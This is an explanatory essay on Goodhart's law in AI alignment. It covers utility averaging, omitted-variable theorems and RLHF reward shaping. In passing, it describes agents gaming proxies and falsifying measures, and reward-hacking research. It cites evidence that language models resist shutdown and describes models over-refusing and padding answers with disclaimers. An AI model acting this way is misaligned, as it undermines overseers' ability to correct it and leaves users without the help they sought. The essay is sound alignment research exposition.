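In 2021 Armstrong returned to averaging in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, with a model that lets variables matter in different ways. *Valuable* variables add to utility in a straight line. *Necessary* variables, such as the existence of conscious minds, have to stay above zero for the valuable ones to count at all. *Disastrous* variables, such as those that measure suffering, do enormous harm if they become very negative. The agent knows how many variables in each group really matter, but not which. For any one guess about which they are, utility is

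(sum of the valuable variables) × N − (sum of e^(−v) over the disastrous variables v),

where N is 1 if all the necessary variables are above zero and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises the average of this utility over every possible guess.

The average weights each valuable variable, and the penalty for each disastrous one, by the probability that the variable matters. If a possibly necessary variable falls to zero, the agent loses a share of the total from the valuable variables equal to the probability that the variable is necessary.

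For example, suppose there are ten candidates for valuable variables, of which five matter, and each stands at 20. The expected total is 100. Suppose there are also 100 candidates for necessary variables, of which ten matter. The expected total drops to 90 if one of these candidates falls to zero, and to 33 if ten do. A disastrous variable with a one in ten chance of mattering lowers the expected total by 0.1 when it stands at zero, by 15 at −5 and by about 2,200 at −10. The agent will therefore take a small risk with one necessary variable if the reward is large enough, but hardly any reward would be large enough for it to let a possibly disastrous variable fall far.

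A variable can belong to more than one group. Happiness may be valuable at ordinary levels and disastrous below some critical point, so the agent can put happiness in the valuable group and happiness minus the critical point in the disastrous group. To keep a variable v between a and b, a designer can put both v − a and b − v in the disastrous group. This produces something like a homeostatic target with a comfortable range instead of a single best value.

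Armstrong thinks the model can tolerate a wrong estimate of how many variables matter in a group, because the error only multiplies part of the utility by a constant, which usually has a small effect. But he thinks putting a variable in the wrong group can be catastrophic. If a necessary variable at 20 is wrongly grouped with the valuable ones in the example, the agent thinks losing it would lower utility by 10. It would let the variable fall to zero for any larger gain elsewhere, and the true value of the valuable variables would fall from 100 to zero. The model also assumes that every variable people value is on the list. Armstrong says Goodhart's law will always be a problem when a key variable is missing.

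### Averaging or preparing for the worst

Instead of averaging over guesses about which variables matter, a cautious designer might have the agent maximise utility under whichever guess gives the lowest utility. The agent in the 2018 model protected the lowest variable by taking a minimum over variables, but it still averaged over its guesses. In 2021 Armstrong argued against taking the minimum over guesses.

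In one case of the 2018 model, a single stiff variable has a one in ten chance of mattering. An agent that averages over its guesses spends less than 1% of its budget on that variable, and the expected level of the lowest variable that matters is 0.90. An agent that prepares for the worst guess assumes that the stiff variable matters and spends 61% of its budget on it. Every variable then ends at 0.62, almost a third less than the first agent can expect.

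Armstrong's own example is more extreme, with 10²⁴ candidates for necessary variables, only one of which is necessary. An agent that prepares for the worst will protect every candidate, however much of the valuable variables it must sacrifice. If one candidate has already fallen to zero, the worst case is that this was the necessary one, and then the valuable variables add no utility. The agent would therefore give up almost all of them for even a tiny chance of restoring that candidate, although it almost certainly never mattered.

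Optimising for the worst guess also distorts how the valuable variables are treated. If five of ten candidates matter, the worst guess is always that they are the five lowest, so raising any of the others adds nothing. Armstrong considers this a mistake because the valuable group is meant for variables that people are willing to trade off at a constant rate. A designer who thinks a variable needs special protection at low levels should put it in another group as well.

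Armstrong's general argument is that anyone who prefers the minimum of several utility functions to their average must have a reason, and can add that reason to the average. A designer who thinks averaging risks some problem can ask how bad the problem would be and what would be worth giving up to avoid it, then put the answers into the utility function. Armstrong admits that he hasn't fully proved this, and that he built his average with care but his minimum without any. A minimum over well-designed utility functions might behave much like a good average.

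Armstrong's argument is convincing when the designer knows the odds, as in the example of 10²⁴ variables. It is weaker when the odds are guesses, because preparing for the worst case doesn't require knowing them. He grants that an attempt to write down all of people's trade-offs might go wrong by being too clever, so that a cruder rule would be safer in practice. Researchers have continued to work on such rules. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives one method for training an AI system to maximise its worst-case reward when the true reward function is uncertain, and another for stopping training early enough to avoid harm from the proxy reward.

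### Demski's reply

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, wrote *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* in response to Armstrong's earlier posts. "Bayes" refers to Bayesian reasoning, which gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. Demski observes that a utility function that is nearly right may still be dangerous to maximise, and an average of many such functions is also only nearly right. The average may be closer to the truth and withstand more optimisation before it fails, but he sees no reason to think that it would never fail. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth concludes more broadly that the harm done by maximising proxies poses problems for applying decision theory.

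Averaging also gives an agent only a weak reason to hedge. Demski imagines an agent that thinks it equally likely that it should make paperclips or staples. Making 100 paperclips has an expected value of 50, and so does making 50 of each, so the agent has no reason to split production. It might design an object that works as both, but if that object takes more than twice as much metal as a paperclip, the agent does better to make only one of the two products.

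He then asks how much probability the true utility function would need to be safe. Suppose all the functions are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and one plan scores 1 on the true function and 0 on all the others, while another plan does the reverse. The agent chooses the first plan only if the true function has a probability above one half. If the true function had a probability of 40% and 600 wrong ones had 0.1% each, the agent could choose a plan that scored 0 on the true function, provided that the plan scored 1 on all 600 wrong ones.

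Armstrong answered that this is correct only if the true function is roughly linear in resources. If it falls steeply when a key variable is lost, the agent will avoid losing that variable even when the function has a low probability. Diminishing returns solve the paperclip problem in this way. With square-root value, making half of each is worth 7.1 and making only one is worth 5. But the less probable a function is, the steeper its fall must be to change the agent's choice. At a probability of 0.1%, the loss must be more than 999 times the gain to all the other functions. Armstrong suggested that the best utility function looks like a soft minimum of some of the variables, and that an agent unsure which ones should use a soft minimum of all of them, with different weights.

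Demski agreed that some further assumption was needed, but he was reluctant to make one about resources. He hoped that the plausible utility functions would overlap, because each has to fit the same evidence about people. A plan that was terrible under one would then often be bad under others. He didn't think this was quite enough either.

Demski also mentioned combining the functions by raising each to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. The agent would then never reduce any of them to zero for the sake of the rest. He expected this method to have its own problems. One clear problem is that a foolish hypothesis with a probability of one in a million could rule out any plan that scored zero on it, just as the true function could.

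### Beliefs that are wrong about themselves

Averaging over utility functions gives the best available result if the agent's probabilities are right. *AISC team report*, written in 2023 by participants in the AI Safety Camp research programme, explains why. Even if a proxy is correct on average, the highest-scoring action's proxy score is probably an overestimate, so an agent that picks that action will usually get less value than the score indicated. A Bayesian agent allows for this by lowering high scores according to how unreliable they are.

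Suppose that the true values of actions average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). A familiar action has a proxy score of 2, with an error standard deviation of 0.5. A strange action has a score of 5, with an error standard deviation of 3. The agent should expect a true value of 2 / (1 + 0.5²) = 1.6 from the familiar action and 5 / (1 + 3²) = 0.5 from the strange one, so it chooses the familiar action despite its much lower proxy score.

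But if the agent believes that all errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, it expects 4 from the strange action and chooses it, though on average it will get 0.5. The camp's participants describe this as Goodhart's law one level up, since the agent's estimated beliefs have become a proxy for the ideal ones. They doubt that giving the agent beliefs about its own beliefs would help, because the same problem would recur at the next level.

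Demski had identified two requirements that agents may not meet. The first is *realisability*: at least one of the agent's hypotheses must be true. This may fail because the world is much more complicated than any agent inside it can represent, and because people may have no exact utility function to find. The second is *calibration*: the agent's estimates must be right on average. If actions with an estimated value above 0.99 turn out to be worth only 0.5, a calibrated learner will start to lower such estimates. Bayesian learning doesn't guarantee calibration when none of the hypotheses is true. Even a calibrated agent has little protection in extreme situations, because it has seen too few of them to learn how wrong its estimates tend to be.

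Armstrong accepted that his approach needs realisability, and said his research meets this requirement by defining the right utility function as the result of a process that builds it from evidence about a person, under stated assumptions. The function is then among the possibilities by definition, provided the set is large enough. He added that the agent doesn't have to foresee every future problem, as long as it would recognise each one as a problem if it arose. This answers the technical objection, but the difficulty is now in choosing good assumptions. If they are poor, the process will still produce a function, but people may have no reason to want an agent to maximise it. Demski thought a method that never assumed a true function would be more robust, though he said he might not have fully understood Armstrong's point.

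### Opponents, gamed measures and computation

Armstrong's models treat the variables people value as if they had been chosen at random. A commenter on his 2021 post asked what would happen if an opponent had chosen them, and gave the example of a minefield. Suppose there are three roads and one mine. If the enemy placed the mine at random, a driver faces a one in three risk on any road and may as well take the shortest. But an enemy who knows that drivers reason like this will put the mine on the shortest road. A driver who picks a road at random faces a one in three risk wherever the mine is.

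The commenter noted that planning for the mine to be in the worst place looks a lot like using the minimum, which Armstrong had rejected. An average could still give the right answer if the agent knew how the enemy thought, but it may not. Armstrong had already conceded that his 2018 model doesn't really deal with adversaries.

Demski also thinks that dealing with adversaries requires some randomness. One method he finds promising is *quantilisation*, in which an agent chooses at random from, say, the best 1% of a set of ordinary actions instead of taking the best one. The more certain the agent is about the utility function, the smaller that percentage can safely be. He sees this as evidence that uncertainty should limit how hard an agent optimises, as well as what it optimises for.

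The commenter who raised regime change in 2018 also worried that an action might harm the variables people are known to care about. Armstrong's answer to regime change was that an agent becomes more careful if it expects such a change. The same answer works here, but only for effects the agent suspects. A commenter on Demski's post argued that averaging several measures gives some protection even against effects the agent doesn't suspect. Suppose a clinic can either falsify one of three measures of health, which raises that measure by 1, or make its patients healthier, which raises all three by 0.5. If the clinic cares only about the measure it can falsify, it does better by falsifying it. If it maximises the average of all three, falsifying adds 0.33 and real treatment adds 0.5. The protection disappears if the clinic can falsify all three at once, and the commenter admitted that averaging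 can't make up for measures that are bad enough.

One reader also suspected, without claiming a proof, that there are too many variables for an agent to take them all into account. There are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 variables from 1,000 candidates, so no computer could go through them one by one. For an average of separate variables, it doesn't have to, because the calculation needs only each variable's own chance of mattering. This shortcut fails when variables affect one another. The 1,005 variables form more than 500,000 pairs, and any pair might be complements or have side effects on each other. The objection is therefore weak against Armstrong's 2018 model, but much stronger against a realistic version of it.

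### Asking instead of guessing

The agent in these models never finds out which variables matter, but it would do far better if it could ask. If the agent with 1,000 candidates knew which 100 of them people cared about, it would divide its budget equally among the right 105 variables and raise their average from 1.17 to 3.09. With that knowledge, it could reach 1.17 on a budget of only 143, so it should be willing to spend up to 857 of its 1,000 units on finding out before it spends anything on the variables themselves. A reader pointed out that the 2019 post left out learning, and Armstrong agreed that things go wrong if an agent can learn but acts as if it couldn't.

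A commenter on Demski's post proposed building a system around such questions. It would start with a wide range of possible utility functions and question its overseer until the remaining functions all led to the same advice or no further question could distinguish them. If even one plausible function rated a plan as very bad, the system would ask the overseer about that plan before carrying it out.

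Demski replied that asking questions also uses resources and has diminishing returns. An agent can't spend a galaxy's resources on ever finer details of what people want, so at some point it will stop asking and maximise the average of the remaining functions. These will mostly give similar scores to familiar plans, because they all fit the same evidence, but different scores to unfamiliar ones. Suppose ten equally likely functions remain, and the best familiar plan scores 0.8 on all of them. An unfamiliar plan that scores 1 on nine functions and 0 on the tenth has an average of 0.9, so the agent chooses it, even though it may be a disaster.

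The commenter suggested that the system could refuse any plan with at least a 5% chance of falling below some minimum utility. This rule would block the unfamiliar plan, since the tenth function has a probability of 10%. He found it inelegant because someone would have to choose both the percentage and the minimum.

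## Leaving a valued variable out

Armstrong's agents are unsure which variables matter, but their list includes every variable that people value. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the result may be very bad if people care about one of them. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold.

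Optimising an objective can harm a variable left out of it if both draw on the same resource, even when they have no obvious connection. An agent told to maximise a bakery's output of bread might put another oven in the staff room, because nobody had told it that the staff's rest mattered.

### A proxy with something missing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a model of this process to find out when it does harm. A state of the world, s, gives the level of each of L value variables, which they call attributes. A state is feasible if

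C(s) ≤ 0 and sᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every variable i.

The constraint function C measures how far a state exceeds the available resources, and it rises whenever any variable rises. The lower bound bᵢ is the lowest level that variable i can reach. For a budget of 100 hours, C is the total number of hours minus 100, and every lower bound is zero.

Utility also rises with every variable. The agent's proxy rises with each variable it includes, but it leaves some out. The agent changes the world step by step, through feasible states, until its proxy score approaches the highest possible value. The omission is the agent's only flaw. It faces no uncertainty, and its proxy may weigh the included variables exactly as people would.

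### Why omitted variables fall to their minimum

According to the model's first theorem, if the agent's changes converge on a final state, every omitted variable is at its lower bound in that state. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that an omitted variable is still above its lower bound in the final state.
2. Lower it slightly. The proxy score stays the same, but the new state uses fewer resources.
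3. Use the freed resources to raise a listed variable slightly. The proxy score goes up.
4. So the final state did not have the highest possible proxy score, which contradicts the assumption that the agent's score approaches the highest one.

This proof doesn't depend on the shape of the utility function. A curve with an infinite slope at zero guarantees its variable some of the budget, but the curve has no effect if the proxy omits it.

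The second step is the most doubtful, because lowering a variable does not always free resources. A farmer who wants only milk still has to feed her cows, so their health is protected even if she doesn't list it among her values. But this protection may depend on technology. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies the model to a powerful AI whose proxy leaves out a good that people need to survive, such as fresh water or oxygen. The AI cuts that good to its minimum, typically zero. If the AI can't yet separate the omitted good from the goods it is maximising, people survive until it discovers how.

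Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat optimising as selecting outcomes with higher and higher proxy scores, without moving any resources. Each score is the true goal plus an error. If goal and error follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the average value of the goal rises without limit as the scores do. For example, if the goal has a variance of 4, the error has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, outcomes that score above a very high number m have an average goal value of about 0.8m. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign" because the goal keeps rising even though the correlation between score and goal among the selected outcomes falls to zero. In another of their examples, huge errors are much more common and tend to occur when the goal is low, so selection drives the goal to its minimum.

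The benign case doesn't contradict the theorem. An employer who hires applicants with ever higher test scores doesn't reduce their other abilities, but a school that replaces music lessons with test practice does reduce its students' other abilities.

### When the loss has no limit

An outcome may still be an improvement even if every omitted variable ends at its minimum. In an example from Neth, people value happiness x and beauty y equally, so utility is x + y, and the world allows any non-negative amounts for which 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so utility is 4.25. This is a loss if the agent started from 3 units of each, where utility was 6, but a slight gain if it started from 2 units of each, where utility was 4.

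Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem identifies when an omission can do unlimited harm. The condition is that, setting the lower bounds aside, for every utility level u the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a utility of at least u form a *compact* set, which here means closed (it includes its own edges) and bounded. Roughly, if the agent changes the world far enough in any direction, it either runs out of resources or brings utility below u. When the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to any chosen level, provided that some omitted variable can fall far enough. The converse also holds, so without compactness there is no such guarantee.

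To see why, take the set of states with a utility of at least u. Because the set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. From that state, the agent can lower an omitted variable a little further and use the freed resources to raise a listed one, which gives a higher proxy score than any state in the set. An agent that keeps raising its score therefore has to leave the set, and utility drops below u.

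The condition can fail when utility and the constraint are both linear. If the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y, the agent keeps lowering x to raise y, and each unit moved from x to y adds 1 to utility. Leaving x out of the proxy therefore does no harm, however far x can fall.

Diminishing returns remove this escape. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the set is compact if three conditions hold:

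1. As any variable rises, its marginal value per unit of budget never increases, and it eventually approaches zero.
2. Utility and the constraint are both additive.
3. Each extra unit of a variable always uses at least some fixed amount of the budget.

Under these conditions, each further unit of budget spent on a listed variable eventually adds almost nothing to utility, while each unit taken from an omitted variable reduces utility by at least as much as the one before. The agent keeps making this exchange because its proxy includes only the gain.

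Suppose wealth w and goodwill g share a budget of 4, and utility is (1 − e^(−w)) + (1 − e^(−g)). Goodwill can fall below zero and become hostility. An agent whose proxy includes only the wealth term starts with 4 units of goodwill and no wealth. As it converts goodwill into wealth, utility rises from 0.98 to 1.73 at 2 units of each, then falls back to 0.98 when all 4 units are in wealth. By then the proxy is at 98% of its upper limit. Raising wealth to 9 increases the proxy by less than 2%, but lowers goodwill to −5 and utility to −146.

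### Balance makes forgetting expensive

The same curves that keep an agent from neglecting listed values therefore make it harmful to leave one out. The example of the woman who divides 100 hours between health, friendship and knowledge, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, shows how the two effects compare. The table converts each mistake into hours of lost budget, as in the earlier comparison of wrong weights.

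| Curve | Hours lost by swapping the first two weights | By leaving out knowledge | By leaving out health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| Square root | 14 | 7 | 64 |
| Logarithm | 7 | 100 | 100 |
| Negative reciprocal | 3 | 100 | 100 |

Faster diminishing returns make a wrong weight less harmful to her but a missing variable more harmful. If utility is linear in each variable, she loses nothing when the agent leaves out knowledge, because the best plan gave it no time anyway. If utility is logarithmic, she loses everything, because no amount of the other variables can make up for having no knowledge.

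Giving a valued variable a small weight in the proxy is very different from leaving it out. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an AI agent that divides its effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which its designers evaluate. They assume that the agent has partly absorbed the designers' real aims, so it gives unevaluated aspects a fraction of their proper weight. With diminishing returns, those aspects never get more effort than they should and usually get less. But if the first bit of effort on each aspect is valuable enough (the Inada conditions), they all still get some.

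If the agent planning the woman's time gives knowledge half its proper weight and her curves are logarithms, she studies for 9 hours instead of 17, and her loss is equivalent to only 3 hours. If the agent gives knowledge a hundredth of its proper weight, she studies for 12 minutes and her loss is equivalent to 44 hours, which is still less than half of what she loses when the proxy leaves knowledge out. This is a good reason to include doubtful variables with a low weight, as Armstrong's agents do.

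Wang and Huang call this distortion inevitable, but they assume that evaluation always moves the agent at least somewhat away from its designers' aims. Their more interesting argument is that evaluation can fall behind as an AI agent gains tools. Each pair of tools that the agent can combine may add a new aspect of quality, such as whether it passes the right output from one tool to the next. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If a fixed share of pairs matters and evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of quality that anyone checks shrinks towards zero.

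### A feed that maximises revenue and engagement

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. The first two are easier to measure, so the designers put only those in the proxy.

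Suppose the feed starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, so utility is 16. The table shows what happens as an agent raises both listed variables together and lowers both omitted ones together.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
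| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy works very well for the first half of this path, and utility reaches its maximum. Users are no worse off overall than at the start until the proxy reaches 99% of its own maximum. Utility then falls by nearly 2 units over the last 1%. Designers who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout.

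This example does not quite meet the conditions of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem, although they write that it does. The square of a number falls as the number approaches zero and rises again below zero, so the constraint increases only for non-negative values. Lowering well-being from 0 to −3 would use up resources instead of freeing them, so the agent has no reason to do it. The loss is therefore bounded, and utility ends at 14.14 whatever the lower limit on well-being. An agent that maximised the sum of any three of the four variables would avoid the loss altogether, ending with 5.8 units of each of the three and a utility of 17.3, which is higher than at the start.

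### Whether compactness is the right condition

Neth argues that compactness is too weak a condition, because it implies harm only if an omitted variable can fall far enough. In practice a lower bound may prevent that, as it did for the agent that started with 2 units each of happiness and beauty. Neth also argues that the condition is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. For example, an S-shaped curve can squeeze utility into the range between 0 and 1 without changing the order of any two outcomes. The agent then behaves exactly as before, and people are just as unhappy with the result, but the set is no longer compact.

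He proposes two conditions that depend less on how anyone measures utility. Under *Minimal Balance*, every best feasible state keeps at least one omitted variable above its minimum, so an agent that drives them all to their minimums misses the best outcome. Under *Actual Balance*, some omitted variable is above its minimum today, and every feasible state that puts it at its minimum is worse than today, so the same agent makes things worse.

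Actual Balance is stricter than it needs to be. It fails for the feed, because a state with no well-being can have a utility of 17.3, above today's 16. The agent still does harm there because it drives both well-being and diversity to zero, which limits utility to 14.14. It would be enough to assume that every state with *all* the omitted variables at their minimum is worse than today. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, but a designer can use it to ask whether people would accept the best possible world in which everything missing from the list had fallen as low as it can go.

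An agent that leaves out a valued variable can sometimes still improve on a person's present life. Suppose the woman with square-root curves now gives equal time to health, friendship and knowledge, for a utility of 34.6. An agent that left out knowledge would raise it to 36.1, because it would divide her time well between health and friendship. Neth separates two measures of loss, which differ in this example. This agent leaves her 1.4 worse off than her best split would, but 1.4 better off than she is now. The feed does worse on both measures, with a loss of 5.9 against the best split and 1.9 against the present. Finding and measuring the missing variables would be worth up to 5.9 units of utility if the alternative were to maximise the proxy to the end.

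Harm is also possible when utility has limits in both directions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, let the true reward range only from −1 to 1. They compare an AI that acts without any information, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, with a highly capable AI that pursues a random objective. The first is useless but mostly harmless, while the second may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two. To stay above it, a proxy fixed in advance must contain at least

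D / p

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the greatest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that it could bring about any one chosen outcome. D grows as the value of pursuing a random objective approaches zero.

How worrying this is depends on the numbers. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for random objectives (including an allowance for their spread) and p at one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which a designer could supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far larger. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest describing a single outcome might take terabytes. Any one outcome is also very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer would have to specify perhaps millions or billions of acceptable alternatives.

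Their proof also assumes that an agent who learns how good one outcome is learns nothing about any other, or at least nothing about outcomes outside a known group of similar ones. This is false if utility is additive over a modest number of variables, because a few curves then determine the value of every outcome. So their result matters most if human values have much less structure than the diminishing-returns proposal assumes.

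### Remedies and what they assume

The simplest remedy is to forbid the agent to change any omitted variable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the proxy equal true utility with the omitted variables held at their present levels, so every gain in the proxy is a real gain. But this can rule out most improvements. In the feed, holding diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no room to raise revenue and engagement above their starting total of 2, so the agent would do nothing, although a utility of 20 was possible. The agent also has to avoid affecting variables that nobody has specified. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard, and researchers working on it usually try to limit changes to the world in general.

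The other approach is to let people update the proxy at regular intervals or switch the agent off. On its own, this doesn't guarantee any gain, because the agent could raise a listed variable by a tiny amount while destroying a huge amount of an omitted one before anyone can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the most people can guarantee in this worst case is zero gain, by switching the agent off immediately. This doesn't mean that agents are likely to be so destructive, but any guarantee of a gain has to rest on some assumption about how the agent gets from one state to the next.

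They therefore assume an *efficient* agent, which lowers an omitted variable only when it needs the resources for a listed one. People give it a proxy containing the variables with the highest sensitivity, meaning marginal value per unit of budget. Near the present state, every gain in the proxy is a gain in utility, because resources only move from variables with lower sensitivity to variables with higher sensitivity. For the feed, revenue and engagement each start with a sensitivity of 0.5, and diversity and well-being with 0.07. Optimising the designers' proxy therefore raises utility at first. It stops doing so when all four sensitivities reach 0.1, and switching the agent off at that moment would give the best possible feed.

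The method can also stall far from the best state. Suppose the proxy can hold only two variables, and revenue, engagement and diversity all start at 1 and well-being at 9.85, so that utility is 12.85. No two variables are more sensitive than all the rest. An agent that maximises revenue and engagement might take the resources from diversity, which would lower utility to 12.3.

Combining the two approaches avoids this. At each interval, people give the agent a proxy containing only the most and least sensitive variables, and the agent keeps all the others fixed. From the feed's original starting point, the agent first trades diversity for revenue until both are at 5, which raises utility from 16 to 18. It then trades well-being for engagement in the same way, which raises utility to 20. In general, utility rises with each exchange until all the sensitivities are equal, which is the best state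 under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions.

Neth objects that people who could do this would hardly need a proxy. They would have to measure every variable, including the ones they left out because they were hard to measure, and know how much each contributes to utility. The objection is serious but not quite decisive, because knowing which variable matters most at present is easier than knowing the whole utility function. People who can't put a number on well-being may still notice that it has become the most urgent problem, though they can notice only problems they have thought to look for.

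All versions of this approach need the agent to change the world slowly compared with the time people take to respond, and to accept changes to its proxy. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist being shut down, although it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

He suggests a less demanding method, which is to use the best available proxy, stop when things get worse, and look for a better one. This requires people to know only whether utility is rising or falling. Even that can be difficult if the damage appears years later or something other than the agent caused it. A fall in community well-being might come from a change in the feed or from a recession. Marklund and colleagues propose limiting the agent's capability instead. They prove that, under mild conditions, some proxy with very little information about people's wishes can still do better than acting without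 information, as long as the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. The feed shows the same pattern, but the proof doesn't establish where designers should set the limit.

### Listing everything but weighing it wrongly

A complete list would prevent the failure Russell described, but not every similar failure. Neth pointed out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that omit variables, and that a proxy could instead include every variable but combine them too simply. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that rise with every variable people value but trade them off at the wrong rates. Such an agent wastes nothing and always ends up on the Pareto frontier, but it could end up anywhere on it. Cross and colleagues prove that some proxy of this kind brings utility down to a given level or below if and only if the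 frontier contains a point with utility that low. In their example, a restaurant's agent values both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction, but still gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that match people's values almost everywhere. If the possible states form a continuous range, a designer can test a proxy on randomly chosen states and require that its error rarely exceed a small margin. However strict the test, some proxy passes it and still gives its highest score to the worst state, because its error is a spike so narrow that random samples rarely land on it. They accept that this construction isn't natural. Their results show that bad proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one.

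For the feed, the worst point on the frontier is 10 units of one variable and none of the others. Its utility is 10, which is lower than the 14.14 that results from forgetting two variables. How close a badly weighted proxy brings the agent to this point depends on the shape of the proxy's curves. Suppose the proxy includes all four variables but gives revenue ten times its proper weight. If the proxy is linear in each variable, the agent ends with 9.9 units of revenue and 1 of each of the others, and utility falls from 16 to 12.8. If it is logarithmic, the agent ends with 8.8 units of revenue and 2.8 of each of the others, and utility rises from 16 to 17.1.

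## Diminishing returns in the training of AI systems

A developer who wants a language model to be both helpful and harmless has to combine two values in one number, usually by adding two scores. An extra point on either score then counts the same however high that score already is. Several research groups have instead tried functions with diminishing returns, first in simple simulated worlds and later on small language models.

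### How developers combine several scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually start with a model that has already learned to imitate good responses. They show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the answers. The reward model gives each response a score, and the difference between two scores sets the predicted chance that people will prefer one response to the other. A difference of 2, for example, means an 88% chance that they will prefer the higher-scoring response. The developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

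The penalty takes the place of a budget. Its weight determines how much utility a change to the model must add to be worth making, much as λ did for each hour of the woman's time. The values can also conflict directly, since refusing to answer is usually harmless but rarely helpful.

Developers can train one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then add the two scores, with or without weights. Suppose one response scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, while another scores 1 for each. With equal weights, both total 2, so training does not favour the second response, even though the first may give clear instructions for something dangerous.

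### The Inada Reward Transformation

Maura-Rivero and colleagues bend the scores before adding them. Their Inada Reward Transformation replaces a score r with

v(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ, and
β(r − τ) if r is at or below τ,

where v is the family of curves with the number γ. The threshold τ marks the lowest satisfactory score, β sets the penalty for each unit below it, and γ sets how quickly returns diminish above it.

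They set τ = 0, β = 2 and γ = 1, so a score r above zero becomes ln(1 + r) and a score below zero doubles. Applying this to harmlessness alone gives the dangerous response a total of 4 − 4 = 0 and the balanced one a total of 1 + 0.69 = 1.69. An extra unit of harmlessness is worth two units of helpfulness when the harmlessness score is below zero, but only about a quarter of a unit when the score is 3.

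Despite its name, the transformation does not meet the Inada condition that guarantees every variable a share of the budget, because its slope never rises above β. When β is 2, an extra 20 units of helpfulness make up for a harmlessness score of −10, however dangerous the response is.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the transformation on Gemma 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. They applied it only to the harmlessness score, tried 24 combinations of settings, and picked the one that did best on a validation set. They then compared the resulting model with one trained on the plain sum of the two scores, using about 2,000 test conversations for each quality. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, judged which response was more helpful or more harmless, or whether the two tied.

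The judge declared a tie in 55% of the harmlessness comparisons, and the transformed model won 75% of the rest. It also won 52% of the non-tied helpfulness comparisons. Counting a tie as half a win gives preference scores of 0.61 for harmlessness and 0.52 for helpfulness, where 0.5 means no difference.

In the published examples, the plain-sum model often pads its answers with disclaimers. When asked about hot dog toppings, it offers pleasantries and then warns that it is not a doctor, while the transformed model suggests onions and garlic powder. Such disclaimers can raise a harmlessness score without making an answer safer. Diminishing returns reduce the reward for adding them to an answer that is already harmless.

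### What each setting contributed

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also trained some models with only the curve and others with only the extra penalty. The table shows preference scores against the plain-sum model, including a run from their appendix with a tripled penalty.

| Treatment of the harmlessness score | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Curve and doubled penalty | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Doubled penalty only | 0.57 | 0.59 |
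| Curve only | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Tripled penalty only | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The extra penalty for low scores appeared to matter more than the diminishing returns above the threshold. Without the diminishing returns, the model became slightly less harmless and somewhat more helpful. Without the extra penalty, it often avoided answering, and its helpfulness collapsed. The version with only a doubled penalty is still concave, because its slope drops from 2 to 1 at the threshold. The comparison therefore suggests that a single bend may be enough, not that the function can be a straight line.

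Even this conclusion is doubtful, because some results contradict what the formula predicts. Reducing the penalty from 2 to 1 makes harmlessness less valuable relative to helpfulness, so the model should have become more willing to answer. Tripling the penalty should have made it more cautious, yet the judge found it much more harmful than the plain-sum model.

Chance differences between training runs could explain this. The reported standard errors, about 0.01, are what 2,000 test questions would produce on their own, so they seem to leave out differences between runs. The appendix gives some idea of how large those differences are. When γ = 0 and β = 1, the transformation only subtracts τ from every score. This favours no response over another, so it should not change what the model learns to prefer. Five of the models differ from the plain-sum model only in this way, yet their preference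 scores range from 0.49 to 0.60 for harmlessness and from 0.51 to 0.63 for helpfulness.

One of the five models was trained with 3 added to every helpfulness score. It won 75% of non-tied harmlessness comparisons and 52% of non-tied helpfulness comparisons, the same as the model trained with the chosen transformation. The main result could therefore be luck, or the plain-sum model could have come from an unusually poor run. Researchers would need to train several models with each setting to find out.

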